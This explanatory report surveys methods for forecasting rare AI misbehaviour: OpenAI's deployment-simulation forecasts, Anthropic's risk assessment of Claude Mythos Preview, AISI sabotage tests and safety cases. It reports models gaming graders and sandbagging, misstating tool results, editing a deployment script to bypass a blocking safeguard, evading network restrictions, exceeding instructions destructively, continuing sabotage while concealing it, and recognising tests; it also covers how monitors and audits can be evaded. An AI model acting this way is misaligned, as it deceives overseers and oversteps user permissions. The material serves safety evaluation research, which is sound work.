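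Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found that this problem is common. For the rarest words, the search often found no suitable input and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with such zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates, but a developer would not have those probabilities. The method that assumes independence avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words, because the two parts of the internal state are not independent.

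Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. If one state in ten passes each stage, one in a billion passes all nine. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the older method, but the older method scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates. A developer worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer the older method, though she could not know by how much it overestimated the probability.

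More recent work at the Center uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the spread of values inside the network changes. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need. Ordinary sampling with that budget would nearly always have found none.

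Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on untrained networks, with inputs that followed a known formula. At eight layers, the most detailed versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling. Extending the approach to trained networks will probably require information about how training shaped the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, analysing a network can always do at least as well as sampling from it. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

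### Between a sample and a proof

An extreme-value forecast is closer to a sample than to a proof, because it starts from observed behaviour and adds an assumption about untested queries. Developers can build a track record by testing that assumption on many models, but a good record would not rule out an unusual failure in the next one. If someone trained a model to misbehave only when a query contains a secret phrase, its elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries could all be close to zero, and the line through the ten highest would not reveal the risk. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs from common ones if the common ones carry little information about it.

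A heuristic argument could in principle reveal the phrase, because whatever makes the model respond to it must be in the weights. Like a proof, the argument would cover every input in a specified distribution, including inputs nobody has tried. Both depend on someone specifying that distribution, and real users might depart from it. But a correct proof stays correct whatever else we learn about the program, while noticing one overlooked connection could raise a heuristic estimate a thousandfold, as in the example of the two conditions.

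A heuristic estimate can be weaker evidence than a modest sample, even though it resembles a proof in some ways. Statisticians can calculate how often a random sample of a given size will be misleading, but nobody can yet do the same for a heuristic argument about a trained language model. Wu and colleagues prove that the average error is small for a class of networks similar to those in their experiments, but the average is over networks with random weights. Training makes a network's weights far from random, so the result doesn't carry over to trained networks. Rabin's theorem about primes, by contrast, holds for every odd composite number.

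The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Such training could make a catastrophe less likely, or it could produce a model for which the estimate is badly wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that still works when the model is trained to lower its estimate. Researchers can check an estimator on failures common enough to count, as Wu and Hilton did with billions of runs of tiny models, but a developer would need it most for failures too rare to check.

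## OpenAI's predictions of misbehaviour before release

Forecasts of common failures are easier to check than forecasts of rare ones, because a popular model produces enough examples within weeks. OpenAI has begun to build a track record of such forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

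### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps. The researchers start with a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user discussed a tax form with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to look up a deadline, GPT-5.4 receives the same discussion and request. Its reply is good evidence of what it would have done in GPT-5.2's place.

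In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then finalise their list of categories and the instructions for recognising each one, and count the replies in each category. If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, they forecast the same rate in real replies. After release, they grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates. Unlike Anthropic's extreme-value forecasts, this method requires no assumption about the shape of a distribution's tail.

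The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories ranged from sexual content and harassment to inventing facts and claiming to have finished work the model had not done. The researchers left out business customers, users who had not agreed to share their data, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore apply best to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

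The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones the researchers made without knowing the outcomes. They publicly registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until the next day. The April forecasts are the main ones, and they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the forecasts as preregistered but doesn't mention that they were updated after release.

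### Did misbehaviour rise or fall?

A developer first wants to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the old one. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7.

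The simulation's 92% success rate covers only the nine categories that the standard tests also measure, though The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents it as covering all 20. Across all the categories that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The gap between 12 and seven also comes from few cases. The two methods differed in only five of the 13, and three of those were about extremism. The standard tests had drawn no extremist answers from any of the models, so they predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. That is fair, because a test that cannot detect a change is no use for predicting one. But without those three cases the scores would be nine and seven out of ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, so for the other nine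 the researchers already had the outcomes when they ran the simulation.

### How often GPT-5.4 misbehaved

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
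| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 misstated tool results three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly (first row). The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking (last row), in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast.

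Across all releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Someone who knew only that models invent facts more often than they promote extremism could achieve a good correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gives nearly the same correlation and about the same median error as the simulation.

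Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, a measure that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. The result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. On this measure, the simulation's success with tool results and its failure with invented facts almost cancelled out.

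They point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This division favours the simulation, however, because a category falls in the first group only if the old rate was off by at least that factor. It is like comparing a weather forecaster with the rule "same as yesterday" only on days when the weather changed.

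Before release, a developer also has only the simulation's predictions of which categories will change, and these can be wrong. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three, which were harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a clear improvement but the model got worse.

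The simulation did better against the standard tests, with p = 0.047 for the nine categories they share. But those tests were a weak baseline, because they measure how a model handles difficult prompts, and the researchers had to convert the scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. The result also depends on the version of the forecasts. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before release and 0.006 with the updated ones. The second figure rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected two errors in the data for the other methods. Because they had seen the outcomes by then, they caution against treating the final figure as confirmation of their hypothesis.

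### Where the errors came from

A simulation can give the wrong rate of misbehaviour because users change what they ask, or because the replay differs from real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation of GPT-5.4, using conversations that people had actually had with it. Any difference between the rates in the two simulations came from the change in conversations, and any difference between the second simulation's rate and GPT-5.4's real rate came from the replay.

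The replay caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the fix would make the method much more reliable, though only new forecasts can show whether it has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety report for the next model, still called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases".

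Developers can look for such biases before release by replaying the old model, whose real rates they know. The simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 38 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor would have raised it from 37 to 54, closer to the real rate of 63. But for non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with a fraud, the same method would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 12 to about 8 when the real rate was 11.

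The rates also vary while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. The variation limits how accurate any single forecast can be, and the researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

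### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A new model might recognise that a replayed conversation is a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, the forecast of misbehaviour will be too low.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before each reply, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

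| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test by a copy of GPT-5.2 | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

GPT-5.2 identified almost every traditional test, often from its format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it wrongly labelled as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, so it apparently could not tell the two apart.

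This is good evidence that replayed chats seem real to GPT-5.2. However, the first measure shows what the model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it notices while answering a user. The other two catch only the suspicions it writes down. Later models may also be harder to fool, especially in longer tasks.

### Coding agents

Tasks in which the model acts through tools are much harder to replay. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other computers. If the new model ran such commands on live systems, it could cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict.

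Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past commands and responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

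A judge may do no better than guessing because it is a poor judge. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it may have rated its own output as plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with a newer model as the judge, which picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. By this measure, the later simulation was less realistic than the earlier one, though the judge was still fairly close to guessing.

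The same simulation suggests that evaluation awareness is rising. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of 54,218 coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. In the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76%. Astra may show these signs more often than other models in any setting, or it may detect flaws in the simulation that they miss. To find out which, OpenAI would need to compare the 9.6% with Astra's rate in real use.

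OpenAI used the simulation to forecast serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags for such actions and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It also remains when we leave out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, though this would miss any such awareness that Astra's reasoning did not show.

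### Who grades the replies?

Nobody could read a million conversations, so in the ChatGPT study another language model, GPT-5, graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. This can make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because grading errors that affect both sets equally cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose a model deceives users in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects only half of these cases. The forecast and the observed rate would both be about 100 per 100,000, so the forecast would seem accurate even though users encountered twice as much deception as either figure indicates.

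The GPT-5.5 system card gives some evidence of how well such graders find serious misbehaviour by coding agents. People at OpenAI had identified 21 real cases, and the automated monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted each known kind in turn from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so the probability of detecting a new kind of serious misbehaviour could be below one half, even when the sample contains it.

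Graders also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had made some accurate statements look false.

Deception is especially hard for a grader to detect because an honest mistake and a lie can look identical, and the grader often relies on the chain of thought to tell them apart. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. Less revealing reasoning could therefore explain some of the fall from 73 flags to 34. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a monitor can detect some misbehaviour, such as deleting a database, from the model's actions alone. However, OpenAI judged misalignment in this simulation from the chain of thought.

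The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has an even shorter record. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. However, they already knew about the problem when they ran this test, and it was fairly common. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They concluded that no new kind of misalignment was occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, which one past success does little to support.

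### What outsiders can check

OpenAI built the simulation, made the forecasts, trained the grader and held the only copy of the outcomes. But it registered the forecasts publicly, a safeguard that kept the researchers from quietly changing them afterwards. The researchers also reported corrections that weakened their own case. In one, someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of inventing facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. OpenAI also publishes unflattering results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how deployment simulation contributed to the company's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped users' intentions more often than its predecessor.

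Still, readers have to trust OpenAI about what was in the logs, and they can't repeat the test, because the conversations are private.

Public data can partly substitute for OpenAI's own. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

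Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Tool use is a bigger obstacle. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks as in all the others. This is not surprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages.

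An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat to check a company's published rates for ordinary conversations. She would probably notice if the company had understated harassment by a factor of ten, but not if it had understated it by half. She could also test several companies' models on the same conversations. She would need early access to a model to do any of this before its release. She knows how accurate WildChat is only because OpenAI compared it with private data, so for another company's models, that company or an auditor with access to its logs would have to repeat the comparison.

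An auditor could solve more of the problem by running the grader on the real conversations herself and checking a sample of its decisions by hand, without publishing any of the conversations.

### From common lapses to severe harm

None of these forecasts tells us much about a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of one million includes at least one such failure is

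1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%, so a clean sample should barely change anyone's credence that the model has this flaw. A sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including such a failure, and the grader would still have to recognise it. In practice, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The Astra simulation has the same limit. OpenAI's monitor gives a higher rating to actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and no session received it. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with such behaviour in up to one task in 18,000.

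Some dangerous situations rarely come up in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute does not know how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behaviour. But a random sample of office coding tasks would probably contain nothing like this exercise, so the low rate of serious flags in such a sample could not have predicted the result.

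The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. If one task in a million puts the model in a situation like the exercise, and it attacks outsiders in 12% of those, the overall rate is about one in eight million. A company can estimate the 12% from targeted tests and use its logs to estimate how often the situation arises. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future versions of their method, which would sample more of the riskiest conversations and then correct for the oversampling. This works only for situations somebody has thought to look for.

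Common lapses might also be a sign of severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 to judge replies to WildChat conversations from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic that tests for high-stakes misbehaviour such as resisting oversight. The two methods ranked those eleven models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because models that behave badly in ordinary chats also behave badly when the stakes are high, or because Petri's scores also mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. They also worry that the judge might have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

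Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. Users who know that a model can work for days will give it tasks that nobody gave its predecessor, and the model will have many more chances to go wrong than in a single reply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of such a model. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it while building new tests.

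## Claude Mythos Preview: judging a model that can recognise tests

In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could sometimes recognise tests. It was far more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, especially at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Largely for that reason, Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. But Anthropic's own staff had been using the model since 24 February to write code, generate data and help with research, so the company needed to know whether it might do serious damage from inside Anthropic.

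### "Very low, but higher than for previous models"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026, revised 10 April) rates the risk that the model's misaligned actions will substantially contribute to a seriously harmful outcome as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers harm the model might do on its own initiative, but excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Most of the harm would be indirect. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments could distort safety research, leave security holes or corrupt the training data of later models. Anthropic gives priority to actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

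The verdict combines Anthropic's "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt such things with its view that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of most serious attempts. Anthropic applies both judgements to six scenarios and rates the factors that reduce the risk in each. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are moderate, 10 are weak and none is strong. The overall risk is therefore very low only if several imperfect protections do not fail together. These protections are not entirely independent, because the case in every scenario relies on the model probably having no tendency to make such attempts. If Anthropic is wrong about that, the case weakens in all six.

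Anthropic also calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and explains the apparent conflict by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because they hire her for harder climbs. Similarly, staff gave Mythos Preview harder tasks and watched it less closely.

Anthropic had said it saw an achievable path to much lower risk. In the April revision, it limited this claim to the kinds of misbehaviour it had already found in Mythos Preview.

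### The evidence

Anthropic starts from its experience with earlier models. They were poor at keeping secrets, so heavy use would probably have exposed any model that was pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody saw any sign of this, which suggests that Anthropic's training does not tend to produce such models. Waymo reasons similarly when it counts miles driven by old software as evidence about the new. In both cases, the evidence is weaker the more the new system differs from the old. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been on theirs, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before.

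Training records provide more direct evidence. Models learn partly by attempting tasks that a program or another model scores, and some find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic searches the records for this automatically. When researchers tested a key part of the search on realistic examples of such cheating, it flagged about 90% of them reliably enough to count as a severe problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the longer safety report on the model, reports that the search of Mythos Preview's own training found that the model got round network restrictions in about 0.01% of attempts and downloaded data that helped it finish the task. The reviewers saw no sign that it had a goal beyond the task.

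Anthropic argues that the model would struggle to carry out the six scenarios secretly, not that it is too weak to cause harm. With enough computing power, unlimited attempts and no monitoring, it might manage everything the scenarios require. In one set of tests, a model has to complete a main task and a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never succeeded.

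A model might fail such tests on purpose to seem harmless. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because the scores rise plausibly from one model to the next, and a score that fits the trend would be hard to fake. But Mythos Preview did surprisingly worse than Opus 4.6 on two related tests. In a separate test of research ability, it had several results that were unfairly good, and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. So Anthropic's belief that the model cannot hide much rests partly on tests that the model could have failed on purpose.

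The behavioural evidence comes mainly from about 2,300 automated investigations, in which another model invents situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on nearly every measure of safety.

Researchers also studied the network's internal activity. One of their tools translates this activity into short English descriptions, which can reveal things the model does not write down. In one training task that forbade macros (small automated scripts), the model used them anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. According to the tool's output, the model was reasoning about how to mislead its grader, but its written reasoning did not mention this.

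The model's written reasoning may also be less reliable because of a technical error, which gave the scoring programs access to that reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Training could therefore have rewarded the model for reasoning that looked good, but Anthropic does not know whether the error had any effect.

None of this evidence revealed a hidden goal, and Anthropic considers three explanations. The model may have no hidden goal, it may have concealed one, or the assessment may never have created a situation that would bring one out. Anthropic thinks the first is by far the most likely. In the other two cases, the assessment would have missed a real flaw, so a clean result is weaker evidence the more probable those cases are.

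### What a clean result is worth

The detection probability is the chance that an assessment finds a flaw that is really there. Suppose an assessor begins with a credence of 2% that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw. Her assessment raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models, so the other 95% get a clean result. If it finds 90% of real flaws, her credence after a clean result should be

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002

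or about 0.2%. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on detection:

| Chance of flagging a flawed model | Credence in a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 5%, the same as for a sound model | 2% |

In the last row, the model hides its flaw perfectly. The assessment flags it only as often as it would flag a sound model, so a clean result is no evidence that the model is sound.

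In practice she will not know the detection probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a flawed model could always hide its flaw from this kind of assessment, and that otherwise the assessment would find the flaw 90% of the time. One clean result should lower her credence to about 0.6%. More clean results will lower it further, but never below 0.4%, because a model that can always hide its flaw would pass every time. To go lower, she needs evidence that the model could not control.

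Anthropic has tested its audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether the audits catch them. In the first three exercises, the audits found the misaligned models. In the fourth, the audit missed a model trained to put errors into code only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce.

If we treat the exercises as independent trials, three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the detection probability. Starting from the 2% credence and the same false-alarm rate, the assessor's credence after a clean audit could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.7%. This range may be too narrow, because the earlier exercises used weaker models than Mythos Preview, and a flaw that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than one that researchers plant.

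Anthropic's monitoring of everyday use detected harmful behaviour in the model that the audit missed, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data that had caused this behaviour. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, as long as they do not all miss the same flaws.

### How often the model suspected a test

Evaluation awareness can lower the detection probability if a flawed model behaves better when it suspects a test. OpenAI measured this awareness by replaying real conversations, and Anthropic looked for it in Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as in its words. A tool that translates this activity into English suggested that the model considered the possibility of a test, without saying so, in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural suite.

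The rate was lower when measured by individual replies. About 7.6% showed awareness of a test, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. These figures exclude conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. Only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) from real coding sessions at Anthropic showed signs of suspicion, so the model was responding to something that distinguished many of the tests from ordinary work. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since a high-stakes situation might arouse suspicion even if it were real.

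These rates are rough because nobody can tell with certainty whether a model suspects it is being tested. A second method agreed only weakly with the first. Anthropic had not used the new measure on earlier models, so it cannot say whether the 29% is an increase.

If a flawed model behaved well only when it suspected a test, the 71% of conversations without that suspicion could still expose it. This is less reassuring than it would be if suspicion were spread evenly, because suspicion was especially common in tests where the model faced shutdown, had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation or came across evidence of wrongdoing. Those tests bear most directly on whether a model would act against its developer. Mythos Preview's scores on them were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere, which is some evidence that suspicion did not change its behaviour.

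Anthropic also tried to make an early version of the model less suspicious by weakening patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned testing less often and cooperated somewhat more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and there was little effect on power-seeking. If the model had behaved well only because it suspected a test, we might expect a larger change. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that this technique would expose such a model, and did not use it in the most realistic tests.

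The company relies most on records of real use by its staff, because these contain no test for the model to recognise. But it can collect this evidence only once people are already using the model.

### What the first 24 hours missed

Mythos Preview's progress during training worried Anthropic, so the company took the new step of keeping the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours. During that time, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal secrets, and researchers replayed a week of real requests from staff. The team found no consistent misaligned goal and recommended going ahead.

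Testing revealed some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks unnoticed, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had made up. But Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later use.

Staff and monitors found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single job on a shared server, and it shut down everyone's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page. In a third, it accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out, submitted that answer, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

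Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal. Anthropic changed the training in response and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. But when it first let staff use the early versions, it did not know how risky they were.

Anthropic gives three reasons for missing this behaviour, none of which involves the model recognising a test. The behaviour tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard for automated testers to imitate. Only a small group could use the model during the 24 hours, so they gave it fewer kinds of task than later users would. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

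The model's misbehaviour was even harder to detect because it was rare. Later monitoring found that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. A test of 2,000 responses would probably have missed both, even if it had perfectly resembled real work.

Monitors have many more opportunities to catch an attack in real use. Anthropic argues that a model willing to attack at all would probably do so more than once. Suppose it attacks independently, with the same probability, at each of many opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is then at most about 37%, and the remaining probability is split between no attacks and two or more. If the monitors have an independent 60% chance of catching each attack, they have a 94% chance of catching at least one of three attacks.

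That calculation assumes the monitors' misses are independent, which may be false. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring. The monitors caught nearly all the attacks a model devised, but the best human strategy got past them almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit such weaknesses, because it doesn't know about them and can't practise against the monitors. If so, the detection probability is high for the model's own attacks, but this depends on keeping the weaknesses secret from the model.

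### The UK institute's sabotage tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the model worked as a research agent inside an imaginary AI company in 297 scenarios. In some, the research would threaten the model's continued operation.

AISI found no case in which Mythos Preview started to sabotage the work. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of sabotage in scenarios like these. But the model might behave differently outside a test. All the models AISI examined could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. AISI therefore advises interpreting the results cautiously, and adds that it tested only a limited number of situations.

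In a second test, the model took over work in which the earlier reasoning and actions already showed an intention to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless while reasoning otherwise in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so different.

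A model might never meet such a situation in real work, because some other model would have to start the sabotage first. Still, it is harder to dismiss this result than the clean one. We would expect a model that suspected a test to behave better, so suspicion could easily explain good behaviour but not bad. (The model might have taken the situation for fiction and played along, which would weaken the evidence.)

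Claude Opus 4.7, a later model that AISI tested before its release, never actively continued sabotage. This suggests that behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next, so a verdict on Mythos Preview may not apply to other models. Anthropic says its own conclusion has a similar limit, and expects to redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change that conclusion.

### Putting a number on a safety case

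Anthropic's risk report is organised much like a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the usual parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "this model would not sabotage research". The evidence is test results and other facts, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each of which needs its own support.

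In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an early account of how developers could write safety cases for advanced AI, describing four kinds of argument. A developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. With sufficiently advanced systems, the developer might also defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

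Anthropic mostly argues that Mythos Preview is trustworthy and that controls would catch it if it were not. It argues from inability only for the narrower claim that the model could not misbehave secretly for long. But that claim supports both of the other arguments. If the model were better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic believes, clean test results would be weaker evidence that it is trustworthy, and the monitors would be less likely to catch it.

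Setting out the argument this way makes the most important claims easier to find, but it does not show how confident to be in the conclusion. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of the top claim in a safety case about cyber misuse. The safety case argued that a model could not help attackers much. They used language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities of the lowest-level claims. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but the attempt helped to improve the safety case.

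Such a number is hard to defend. Small doubts about separate claims add up, as in the safety case with 1,000 claims, and the total depends on how the doubts are related. If a conclusion requires ten claims and the panel gives each a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The panel's estimates are also hard to check, because nobody has a long record of similar claims that turned out true or false, and language models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The worst error might be to leave out a claim because no one thought of it, as when an aircraft maker never tested an assumption about pilots.

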